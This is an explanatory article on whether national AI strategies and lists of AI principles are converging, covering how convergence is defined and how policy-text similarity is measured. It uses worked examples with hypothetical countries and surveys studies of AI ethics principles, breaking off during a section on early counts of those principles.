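# Do national AI strategies and principles converge or fragment global AI norms?

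## National AI strategies, AI principles and what counts as convergence

A national AI strategy is a government document that covers a whole country and deals only with artificial intelligence (AI). The government uses it to set goals for the technology, such as faster growth or better public services, and to explain how it plans to reach them. In 2017, Canada published what most observers regard as the first one, and by the end of 2025, 95 countries had a strategy. Many governments have also issued AI principles, which are lists of values, such as fairness or transparency, that people who build and use AI systems should respect. These lists usually have no legal force.

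National AI strategies and principles are noticeably alike. This could mean that states are settling on common rules for AI, or that they are using the same terms for different policies.

### Strategies, principles, regional plans and laws

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 states, including some that are not members of the United Nations. They counted a document as a strategy if it was strictly about AI and applied to the entire country, even if it was called an "action plan" or a "policy framework". They excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector or ministry, so they did not count Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service.

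Other scholars define a strategy differently and reach different totals. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts "more than 80" countries with strategies by mid-2025. Half a year of new publications would explain only part of the difference from 95, and the rest presumably comes from the differing definitions.

Faveri and Bhasin sort the contents of a strategy into goals, approaches and principles. A goal is what the government wants to achieve, such as becoming a leader in AI. An approach is how it plans to do so, such as by paying for research or training graduates. A principle is a value to uphold in the process, such as privacy. Principles can also be published separately from a strategy. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) compares 54 declarations of AI ethics, 45 of them national and nine from bodies such as the G7, the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation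 and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Each declaration had a section that explicitly listed its principles, which made the lists easy to extract and compare.

Regional strategies are meant to coordinate policy among a group of states. Faveri and Bhasin found three, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Laws differ from strategies because they can create duties that regulators and courts enforce, while a government can let a strategy lapse without breaking any rule. The EU has its AI Act, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists national AI laws in Japan, South Korea and Italy. Most countries with a strategy have no such law, so strategies and principles are the main written evidence of what their governments intend.

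### From 49 strategies to 95

China and Finland followed Canada within the year. The number of countries with a national AI strategy reached 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. That is about twelve new countries a year up to 2020 and about nine a year since. Faveri and Bhasin counted another 30 strategies in preparation and five that governments had called for but not begun.

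The newcomers are different kinds of countries from the pioneers. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the same yearly survey. Gabon is a recent case. Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, reported at the end of November that officials there had just reviewed the draft with the country's development partners.

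The first wave of national AI strategies, from 2017 to 2019, came from a fairly small number of technologically advanced states and concentrated on research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments. These early movers have since begun updating their strategies. Radu, in *The second generation of national AI strategies*, identifies eight governments that published an updated strategy or action plan between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2025 most major economies had revised their strategies or were doing so. Faveri and Bhasin report that the newer plans give more weight to computing power, data under national control and safety frameworks, while keeping the older aims of innovation and growth.

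Canada's replacement strategy, "AI for All", shows the change. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), the government wants to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and plans a public supercomputer and "sovereign" computing and cloud infrastructure. Aldane's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes a ten-year plan centred on technological sovereignty and public trust.

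Sovereignty here means roughly the ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers, and Stanford HAI calls it a central organising principle of recent AI policy around the world. A researcher who compares strategies by their goals will find more and more governments sharing this one, even though its aim is to rely less on each other. Radu asks whether the second generation of strategies reflects an ingrained "AI nationalism", which a simple count of shared goals cannot show.

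### What convergence means

Political scientists were debating convergence long before AI, mostly over welfare, environmental rules and trade. Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, follows the economist Clark Kerr in defining it as "the tendency of societies to grow more alike". Convergence is therefore a change over time, and identifying it requires comparing policies on at least two dates. If two countries published near-identical strategies in 2019 and have changed nothing since, their policies are similar, but they have not converged since 2019. Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, adds that a study of convergence must also specify the set of countries and the feature of policy being compared (its objectives, its instruments, or the exact settings of those instruments).

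In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) measure convergence with three quantities. One is the degree of convergence, which is how much the standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) falls between two dates. Suppose five countries score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a 0-to-10 scale for the strictness of their AI rules. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. If the scores some years later are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the standard deviation has halved to about 1.4, so the five countries have converged.

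The average has also risen from 5 to 7. This shift is the direction of convergence, which here is towards stricter rules. Direction only makes sense for policies that come in degrees. Subsidising AI research through universities, for example, is neither higher nor lower on a scale than subsidising it through tax credits. Even where a scale exists, people may disagree about which end is the top. Holzinger and Knill give the example of media regulation, where restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information.

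The third quantity, scope, is the number of countries and policies that a given cause of convergence affects, out of all those under study. Convergence among some countries can reduce the degree of convergence among all of them. Suppose six countries have ratings of 4, 5, 6, 5, 5 and 5, and the first three sign a treaty and all move to 9. Those three now have identical ratings, but the standard deviation across all six has risen from about 0.6 to 2. A regional bloc that harmonises its AI rules can in this way make the world more divided.

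Convergence is usually measured as falling variation among countries, but Knill lists other tests, which can give different results for the same countries. One is whether laggards are moving faster than leaders. If a country rated 4 rises to 9 while a country rated 6 rises to 7, the laggard has moved much further, but the gap between them is still 2 points. Other tests track changes in how countries rank, or measure each country's distance from a model, such as the OECD AI Principles or the EU's AI Act. The choice of test matters for AI because falling variation would not show that the world is following Brussels, since countries could become more alike without moving closer to the EU's model.

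Scholars also distinguish between horizontal and vertical convergence. In horizontal convergence, governments at the same level, such as Kenya and Egypt, become more alike. In vertical convergence, a higher body and its members, such as the African Union and Kenya, become more alike.

### Words, commitments and practice

A claim of convergence also has to specify what is becoming more alike. Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, addressed this problem in public-management reform, where experts disagreed about whether the whole developed world was moving in the same direction. Pollitt argued that they were looking at different stages. People may start to talk about the same ideas, governments may decide to adopt the same measures, public bodies may begin to work in the same way, and the results may become alike. Convergence at one stage need not lead to convergence at the next. Britain,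 France, Belgium and Italy all adopted a national citizen's charter, a statement of what people could expect from public services, between 1991 and 1993. But Italy had to relaunch its charter in 1995, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember hearing of it.

National AI policies can converge in their words, commitments or practice, leaving aside results, which depend on much besides policy. In a hypothetical example, the national AI strategies of two countries, Norland and Sudria, both contain the sentence "AI systems must be transparent and fair", so they agree in words. Their commitments differ, because Norland passes a law requiring every public agency to list its AI systems in a public register or pay a fine, while Sudria asks agencies to follow a voluntary code. But Norland's regulator has four employees and has never fined anyone, and the register is nearly empty. Sudria's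 purchasing office, meanwhile, refuses to buy any system whose supplier will not explain how it works. In practice, Sudria's government is more transparent than Norland's, despite its weaker commitment.

A researcher who read only the two strategies would see their agreement but miss the difference in commitments. Reading the laws would reveal that difference but give the wrong idea about practice. Holzinger and Knill study what governments adopt, because the causes of convergence act directly on adoption, but they warn that adopting a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation".

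Faveri and Bhasin use the phrase "divergence within convergence" for states that adopt the same general language but choose different measures to carry it out. How much of this researchers find depends partly on how closely they look, which Houlihan, in *Sport policy convergence*, calls the "altitude" of a study. Houlihan imagines three countries whose spending per head on youth sport draws closer over ten years, while the source of the money changes from the education budget in all three to a different ministry in each. In AI policy, two states may both "support national research", but one may fund university chairs and the other a state-owned data centre. Two studies can therefore disagree about convergence only because one coded the general heading and the other coded the detail.

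### Agreeing to leave something out

If convergence is measured by a fall in standard deviation, national AI strategies converge as much when governments gradually stop mentioning a topic as when they all take it up. When a researcher marks each strategy 1 if it mentions the topic and 0 if it does not, and a share *p* of strategies mention it, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is largest, at 0.5, when half the strategies mention the topic, and falls to 0.3 when either nine in ten or one in ten do.

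Scholars of politics have long treated the failure to raise an issue as something to explain, and Houlihan traces the idea of "non-decisions" to work from 1962. But omissions are hard to interpret. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies and found only 15 with national security as a goal, but they suspect that many governments simply cover it in separate security strategies. They also built their list of topics from the strategies themselves, so it can capture topics that only some governments mention but not topics that every strategy omits. To find a shared omission, a researcher has to look for that specific topic.

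### How policies spread

Convergence is an outcome. Policy diffusion is one of the processes that may produce it, and it occurs when earlier choices by other countries systematically affect what a government decides. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, set out four routes:

- Learning: a government looks at how a policy has worked elsewhere and adopts it because the evidence is good.
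- Emulation: a government copies a policy because states it admires or resembles have it, with little regard to whether it works.
- Competition: a government adopts a policy because rivals for investment or markets have done so and it fears losing business to them.
- Coercion: a stronger state or organisation uses money, market access or threats to get a weaker government to change its policy.

Simmons and colleagues set these against the null hypothesis that each government decided on its own, which a researcher must rule out first. Holzinger and Knill list this among their causes of convergence as independent problem-solving, in which countries face the same problem at about the same time and reach similar answers. This explanation is plausible here because every government encountered generative AI within a couple of years. Borrowing can also fail to produce convergence, since a government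 may alter a foreign policy so much that the two countries end up no more alike than before.

### When a commitment becomes a norm

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave. A state that departs from it is criticized or feels the need to make excuses, so many states doing the same thing is not enough to show that a norm exists. Support for AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies Faveri and Bhasin studied, and they describe it as a baseline expectation for any credible strategy. The people who draft strategies may well share that expectation. But it is hard to picture one government criticizing another for failing to fund machine learning, or the other feeling it had to make excuses, and without such reactions the pattern is a common habit rather than a norm.

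Hardly any norms would exist if they had to be identical everywhere. In *Norm structure, diffusion, and evolution*, Winston (2018) divides a norm into three parts: a problem, a value that makes the problem matter, and a behaviour that counts as the proper response. A norm cluster is a bounded collection of such problems, values and behaviours, which adopters may combine in different ways. For example, one government might respond to the problem of unfair automated decisions by appealing to equality and requiring companies to test their systems for bias. Another might respond to the same problem by appealing to consumer confidence and setting up a voluntary label. Both belong to the cluster if the other adopters accept their versions as "close enough".

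*Ethics Without Teeth?* applies the concept of norm clusters to national AI declarations and concludes that a mix of agreement and difference is to be expected when one spreads. It criticises the concept because every country could join the cluster by declaring support for fairness, without any means of enforcing it. The paper therefore adds a scale of enforceability with three tiers: declarative, procedural and institutionalised ethics.

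If agreement and difference are both signs of a healthy cluster, fragmentation has to be defined by the cluster's boundary. Norms have fragmented when governments no longer see the same problem, or no longer accept one another's responses as versions of the same thing. Norland and Sudria may still be inside one cluster despite their differences over registers and codes. A third country that called a system "transparent" because it reports citizens' behaviour to the police would be outside it, even if its strategy contained the same sentence.

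## How similarity between policy texts is measured

Researchers have five main ways to score the similarity of two policy texts. They can code commitments by hand, count shared words, match shared phrases, compare topics, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These methods often give very different scores for the same pair. Suppose Norland's AI strategy contains the sentence "AI systems should be transparent and explainable", while Sudria's contains "AI systems must be transparent and accountable". On a scale where 1 means identical, these sentences can score anywhere from 0.08 to 1.

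### Coding commitments by hand

In hand coding, a researcher writes a codebook, which is a list of possible commitments with a rule for recognising each one. Coders then read every document and fill in a table of 1s and 0s, as Faveri and Bhasin did for their 74 strategies. A common way to compare two rows of such a table is Jaccard similarity, the number of commitments that both texts contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

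*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If the codebook lists transparency, explainability and accountability, Norland's sentence contains transparency and explainability, and Sudria's contains transparency and accountability. The two sentences share one of the three commitments, so their similarity is 0.33.

The score depends on the codebook. If the researcher treats explainability as part of transparency, the sentences share one commitment out of two. If a single heading, "trustworthy AI", covers everything, they score 1. The score can also depend on items that neither sentence mentions. If the original codebook had seven more such items, Jaccard similarity, which ignores them, would stay at 0.33. If the researcher counted them as agreement, the sentences would agree on eight items out of ten.

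Coders also disagree with each other, and researchers usually report how much with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each find a commitment to transparency in 90 of 100 strategies, and their answers match for 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.44. The closer a commitment is to universal, the weaker raw agreement is as evidence of reliable coding. *Mapping AI Ethics*, by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, reported a kappa of 0.71 just for deciding which documents belonged in its collection of AI ethics charters.

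Hand coding is the only one of the five methods in which somebody reads the text and understands it, but a 1 in the table can still stand for very different texts. "Should" and "must" both get a 1 for transparency unless the codebook has a separate column for strength, like the three tiers of enforceability in *Ethics Without Teeth?*. A code may also record only that a subject came up. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted the 2,923 sentences of 101 official statements into ten categories. All 101 statements discussed compliance with regulations, and only 41 percent defined AI. But an agency that said it used no AI could still count as covering AI use.

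Reading policy texts is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for some of it. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each statement met four standards of plain language, and a human expert did the same for a sample of ten, with agreement between the two at a kappa of 0.70. GPT-5's mistakes included treating abbreviations in the official names of laws as unexplained jargon.

### Counting shared words

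To measure word overlap, software reduces the raw text of each document to its set of distinct words and applies the Jaccard formula to those words instead of the commitments. Norland's and Sudria's sentences each have seven distinct words. They share five ("AI", "systems", "be", "transparent", "and") out of nine in total, which gives 5/9, or 0.56.

Cosine similarity takes account of how often each word occurs. It treats a document as a list of word counts, with one position for every word in the vocabulary, and compares the directions in which two such lists point:

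cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

Every word in the two sentences occurs once, so the cosine is 5 / (√7 × √7), or 0.71. Much of that comes from words like "be" and "and", which say nothing about policy. The usual correction is tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which replaces each count with a weight:

weight = count × ln(*N* / *n*)

*N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a hypothetical collection of 100 strategies, all contain "AI", "systems", "be" and "and". Half contain "transparent", half "should" and half "must", but only ten contain "explainable" and ten "accountable". The four universal words now have a weight of zero, "transparent" has 0.69, and the two rare words have 2.30 each. Norland and Sudria do not share the rare words, so the cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.08.

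This correction suits a search engine better than a study of global norms. If every strategy came to include the word "transparent", the word's weight would fall to zero, and the similarity scores would no longer reflect that shared commitment.

Word counts also ignore word order. *Measuring the Policy Content of Legislation* gives the example of a bill "about jails not hospitals", which has the same word counts as a bill about hospitals not jails. Synonyms count as different words, so if a government replaces "explainable" with "interpretable", its text scores as less similar to others that use "explainable", even though its policy hasn't changed.

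### Matching shared phrases

Phrase matching keeps some of the word order and is the standard way to detect text reuse, meaning the same run of words in two documents. The simplest version splits each text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. Norland's sentence contains five three-word phrases, beginning with "AI systems should" and "systems should be", and Sudria's also contains five. Only "be transparent and" appears in both, out of nine distinct phrases, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. Replacing one word changes up to three phrases, so phrase scores are usually much lower than word scores.

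Scholars of investment treaties have instead used strings of five characters. Opinio Juris' *Computational Analysis of International Law* (2016) describes a procedure in which software splits each treaty into articles and then into overlapping five-character strings, so that "shall be permitted" becomes "shall", "hall_", "all_b" and eleven more. The software then calculates the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity. Using short strings reduces the effect of small changes in wording. A program that matches whole words treats "transparent" and "transparency" as different words, but they share six of their nine distinct five-character strings.

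Alignment is more flexible still, because it allows for mismatched words and gaps. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, originally devised to match genetic sequences, to study about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. The algorithm finds the pair of passages with the highest score, adding points for matching words and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps. With 2 points for a match and a penalty of 1 for a mismatch or gap, the best alignment of Norland's and Sudria's sentences runs from "AI" to "and". It has five matches and one mismatch ("should" against "must"), so it scores 9, while the unbroken phrase "be transparent and" would score only 6.

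Comparing every pair of bills this way would have taken too much computing, so Linder and colleagues first used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each one. This produced about 225 million alignments. The median score was 18, and only about 1.3 million scores exceeded 100.

To check whether high scores indicated similar policies, one test used 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures, which assists state lawmakers, groups legislation by subject. About 6 percent of the pairs of bills came from the same table. Pairs with alignment scores well above 100 nearly always did, but most pairs from the same table had low scores, so the method missed them. On a summary measure that runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false matches and missed ones, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06.

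Two further tests also gave the expected results. Reuse was higher between states where one had a record of adopting the other's policies, and between bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies.

A high reuse score is therefore good evidence that two texts propose similar things, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't. This is probably even more true of AI strategies. American bills are legal texts in one language from similar legal systems, while strategies are mostly prose, which can promise the same thing in many ways. Treaties are closer to bills. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) quotes Allee and Elsig, who found at least a hundred trade agreements that take 80 percent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty.

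### Comparing topics

A topic model starts from a whole collection of documents and looks for sets of words that tend to occur together. The usual kind is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It describes each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of topics. The chance that a word drawn at random from document *d* is the word *w* is then

*P*(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ *P*(*w* | *k*) × *P*(*k* | *d*)

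where *k* runs over the topics. Only the words are known at the start. The software searches for the topics and mixtures that would best account for them, often by assigning every word to a topic at random and then reassigning words again and again until the pattern settles.

A single sentence is too short for this, so suppose the model has read the full strategies. It finds three topics, which a researcher names growth, research and ethics. Norland's strategy is a mixture of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Sudria's is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Hellinger distance between two mixtures *p* and *q* is

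*H*(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√*p*ₖ − √*q*ₖ)²

The distance between two topic mixtures is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common. For Norland and Sudria it is about 0.15, so their policy texts cover topics in similar proportions.

The distance measures only how much attention each strategy gives to each topic. If two governments each devote a fifth of their strategies to regulation, their topic mixtures may be almost the same, even if one proposes a strict law and the other explains why it will never pass one.

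The analyst's choices also affect the result. Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, applied LDA to AI documents from 53 countries, the EU and six international organisations. LDA requires the user to set the number of topics, how evenly topics spread across documents, and how evenly words spread across topics. To avoid depending on any one choice, they built thousands of models and merged their 2,400 topics into 18. The topics still depended on which documents were included. When they analysed the UN documents without the national ones, the World Health Organization's single topic split into two.

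Different methods can give very different similarity scores for the same two documents. *Intersections Between Government Data and AI Strategies* (Mahetaji, Zogheib and Spencer, 2025) compares the data strategy and the AI strategy for Canada's federal public service. Their cosine similarity was 0.81 when calculated from tf-idf vectors but 0.03 when calculated from topic mixtures. Mahetaji and colleagues conclude that the strategies cover different topics in similar words.

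They may be right, but both numbers partly reflect how small the collection is. With only two documents, the plain tf-idf formula gives every shared word a weight of ln(2/2), or zero, so the cosine would also be zero. A result of 0.81 means the calculation used either a larger reference collection or a variant of the formula that leaves some weight on shared words. The topic model found one topic about data, one about AI and a third for everything else. With topics that broad, a data strategy and an AI strategy could hardly have overlapped much.

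### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model converts a sentence or longer passage into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred or more. Developers train the model on many pairs of texts, adjusting it until related texts have similar lists and unrelated texts do not. Researchers then compare the lists with the same cosine formula as before. If a model produced only three numbers per text and gave Norland's sentence (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and Sudria's (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), the cosine would be 0.99.

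Embeddings can capture similarity between texts that share no words. A program that counts words would find almost nothing in common between "Citizens have a right to know why a computer refused their application" and Norland's sentence, but a good embedding model will place the two fairly close together. However, nobody can say exactly what makes two texts close, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no agreed meaning. Texts on the same subject also tend to end up close together even if they disagree about it.

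Embedding models can score a sentence as more similar to its contradiction than to a sentence that agrees with it. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues report that a widely used model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". They attribute the problem to the way these models learn about words from the words around them. "Real" and "hoax" appear in much the same contexts.

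Newer general-purpose models have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that human judges had rated almost equivalent and with a version that reversed its meaning. Eight of nine models scored the reversed headline as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. One model gave the reversal 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The models did better on a large set of sentences, where they scored two sentences that human judges considered very similar as closer together than a sentence and its own negation in 77 percent of cases.

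### "Should" and "should not"

The same thing happens with the simpler measures. Suppose a third government writes "AI systems should not be transparent and explainable". This sentence contradicts Norland's, while Sudria's is compatible with it, but the contradictory sentence scores as more similar to Norland's on every automatic measure in the table.

| Comparison with Norland's sentence | Sudria: "must be transparent and accountable" | Third government: "should not be transparent and explainable" |
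|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded commitments (Jaccard) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Distinct words (Jaccard) | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Word counts (cosine) | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| tf-idf weights (cosine) | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Three-word phrases (Jaccard) | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Alignment score | 9 | 13 |

(The tf-idf figure assumes that half the strategies in the collection contain "not".)

Routine text preparation can worsen this problem. Before counting, researchers often delete "stop words", very common words such as "the" and "is". Gornet and colleagues used a standard English list that includes "should" and "not", and also removed words of fewer than three letters. After that treatment, Norland's sentence and its negation both become "system transparent explainable". This does little harm in their study, which examined the themes AI charters discuss, but it would make a study of what the charters demand unreliable.

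A similarity score can place opposing policy statements close together, such as "the government will introduce a general law on AI" and "the government will not introduce a general law on AI", or a ban on facial recognition in public places and a refusal to ban it. National policies differ most on these questions, whereas no government is likely to say outright that it opposes transparency.

Researchers have partial remedies. Truong and colleagues retrained a model on sentences paired with hedged and negated versions of themselves, and its score for the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39. Its average on a broad set of ordinary language tasks also fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. Without retraining the models, Cao gave more weight to the numbers in each embedding that change most when a sentence is negated. Most published comparisons of policies use neither technique, so someone has to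 read the high-scoring passages before concluding that they agree.

### Reuse and meaning in Australian AI statements

Word-based and meaning-based measures can disagree without either being wrong. For example, *No Fate But What We Make* (Schoch, 2026) found that American, European and Chinese documents had distinctive vocabularies but increasingly shared concepts. A project in Australia applies both kinds of measure to the same texts and keeps the results separate.

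Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements on how they use AI. *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) saves a copy of every statement once a day and records each change. Its record began on 11 November 2025 and covered 112 statements and 436 changes by 12 June 2026 (APS AI Tracker, *About this tracker*).

To measure reuse, the program strips out links, punctuation and capital letters and then looks for passages that match exactly across agencies. The APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* explains how the site colours each passage by how widely it occurs, from text that is unique to one statement to text that an agency shares with 25 or more others. It also gives every statement an originality score:

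originality = length of text neither shared with other agencies nor taken from the template / total length

The template is the wording of the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's AI policy and publishes a model statement. A score of 80 percent means that a statement is mostly in the agency's own words. In June 2026 the APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed 175 groups of shared passages and put the health department's statement at 0 percent. The Digital Transformation Agency also scores low, because nearly everything it writes is in the template by definition. (The tracker also logs where it first observed each passage, which bears on who copied whom.)

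The program calculates similarity separately, by making an embedding of each statement and comparing it with the others using cosine similarity. If two agencies had written Norland's and Sudria's sentences, exact matching would find no shared passage and both would count as original, but their embeddings would probably be close.

A pair of statements with high similarity and high originality could come from two agencies that do the same things and describe them independently. The similarity could also come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, which requires every agency to explain how it "uses, governs and manages AI", so all the statements answer the same questions. Agencies can also share passages because they quote the same outside source. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Institute of Family Studies* reproduces a statement that opens with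 template language, continues in the institute's own words and then quotes the OECD's definition of AI. Any two agencies that quote this definition share that passage, even if neither copied the other.

### How alike are any two policy texts?

Two documents about AI written by civil servants will resemble each other to some degree, whether or not anyone intended it. A similarity score therefore means little without a baseline, which is the score expected for a pair with no special connection. IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com*, which describes the five-character method, makes the same point about treaties, explaining that a single raw score is not very informative and that the insight comes from comparing scores across many pairs.

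Methods differ widely in the scores they give to unrelated texts. For sentence pairs that human judges had rated between 0 and 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Cao found that most embedding models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family of models gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.7 could therefore mean that two texts are closely related in one model and almost unrelated in another.

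One solution is to express each score as a distance from the average:

*z* = (*s* − *m*) / *d*

Here *s* is the pair's score, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the comparison pairs' scores. Suppose two strategies have an embedding similarity of 0.90, and the comparison pairs average 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then *z* is 1, which is unremarkable. If the same strategies share 0.30 of their phrases, and the comparison pairs average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, *z* is 4. The phrase overlap is therefore a much stronger sign of a connection than the embedding similarity, even though its raw score is lower.

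What a similarity score means depends on the baseline. Compared with random government documents, two AI strategies will look alike simply because both are about AI, so the better baseline is other AI strategies, against which they will look alike only if they share more than their topic. Pan and colleagues chose their baseline well when they studied plain language in Australian AI statements. The statements met on average only 1.55 of the four plain-language standards, but 50 other documents from the same agencies' websites, such as privacy policies and copyright notices, averaged only 1.84 and failed in much the same places. This suggests that most of the problem was how Australian agencies write in general rather than the difficulty of explaining AI.

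Measuring convergence also requires a baseline for change over time. If strategies become more similar on average between 2019 and 2025, part of the increase may come from new terms, such as "generative AI", that entered every country's documents at about the same time. Researchers could check this by measuring whether newspaper articles about AI from the same countries also became more similar. If they did, the strategies may only reflect a broader change in how people write about AI.

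### Length and boilerplate

Document length can distort a score badly. Suppose Sudria copies the whole of a short declaration, with 500 distinct words, into a strategy with 5,000. The Jaccard similarity of the two documents is at most 500/5,000, or 0.1, even though the strategy contains every word of the declaration. When lengths differ this much, a better measure is containment, which divides the shared words by the number in the shorter text and here gives 1:

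*C*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

Raw alignment scores are biased toward longer documents, which have more room for long matches. Embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, blur the contents of long documents. One paragraph on biological weapons would barely affect the embedding of a hundred-page strategy about economic growth. Researchers can avoid this blurring by comparing documents paragraph by paragraph.

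Boilerplate is standard wording that has little to do with the policy in a document. Linder and colleagues found that state bills are full of it, such as the formula with which a legislature enacts a law. They reduced its influence by comparing each alignment with 1,000 others chosen at random:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the random alignments)

An alignment that scores 100 drops to 40 if its words have an average similarity of 0.6 to the random sample. An earlier study of bills in Congress instead trained a model on matches that people had labeled as boilerplate or substance, which takes more work and forces every passage into one of those two categories.

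Boilerplate is harder to identify in AI policy. A minister's foreword about the promise of AI probably qualifies. But "AI should be transparent, fair and accountable" is also a stock phrase, and whether governments mean anything by it is the question at issue. The adjustment used for state bills would give that sentence less weight the more governments shared it.

### Translation and English-only samples

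Most governments do not write in English. The Spanish sentence "Los sistemas de IA deben ser transparentes y explicables" means the same as Norland's sentence but shares no words with it, so word overlap and phrase matching both give zero. A topic model run on untranslated documents will mostly sort them by language.

Translating the texts into English makes them comparable, but the translator's choices affect the measured similarity. Translating "deben" as "should" makes the sentence identical to Norland's, while choosing "must" lowers the share of three-word phrases in common from 1 to 0.25 and makes the commitment seem stronger. Using the same translation software for every document can also make the texts look more alike, because it may turn different expressions in different languages into the same English phrase. Some embedding models can compare texts in many languages without translation,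 but they may work better for some languages than for others, so each pair of languages needs its own baseline.

Traces of translation can be mistaken for findings. One of the 18 topics that Singh and colleagues identified is prominent in strategies from Latin America and Spain, and one of its characteristic words is "axis". Spanish-language plans commonly call their main sections *ejes*, or axes, where an English plan would use "pillars". These countries may well share priorities, but they could be grouped together partly because their plans use the same word for sections.

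Many researchers avoid these problems by leaving out documents in other languages. The Future of Life Institute's dashboard of national AI strategies, which Yelizarova (2022) describes in *Characterizing AI Policy using Natural Language Processing*, could only process English texts. Gornet and colleagues dropped 69 of the 677 documents they could open because they were drafts, were not in English or existed in English only as unofficial translations. To show how translation can change meaning, they cite a Chinese term usually translated as "harmony", whose moral associations in English may be closer to the translator's ideas than to the author's.

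Restricting a sample to English documents is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves only policies from countries that govern in English and from governments that paid for an official translation, presumably because they wanted foreigners to read it. A government writing for foreign readers has good reason to use terms they already know, so an English-only sample is likely to make the world's AI policies look more alike than they are.

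## How far lists of AI principles agree

Lists of AI principles are short and usually numbered, so they are much easier to code by hand than whole strategies. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly counted the values in these lists, and transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy have almost always ranked near the top. But the studies count many of the same documents, and each of these words covers different and sometimes conflicting demands.

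### The first counts

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard University seemed to hear about a new set of AI principles every other day, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Fjeld recognised some of the vocabulary each time but wondered how similar it really was.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, published one of the first studies of how far AI principles agree. They searched online directories, Google and reference lists for guidelines in five European languages and found 84 documents. Companies had issued 19 of these and government agencies 18, and most of the rest came from universities, professional associations and international bodies. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents, and no country in Africa or South America produced any. One researcher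 tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the 1,180 tags about ethics into eleven principles.

Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and no others appeared in more than half. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

This ranking partly reflects how many ideas each label covers. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice and fairness if it mentioned any of 16 ideas, including equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits. The dignity label covered only one idea, which 13 documents mentioned.

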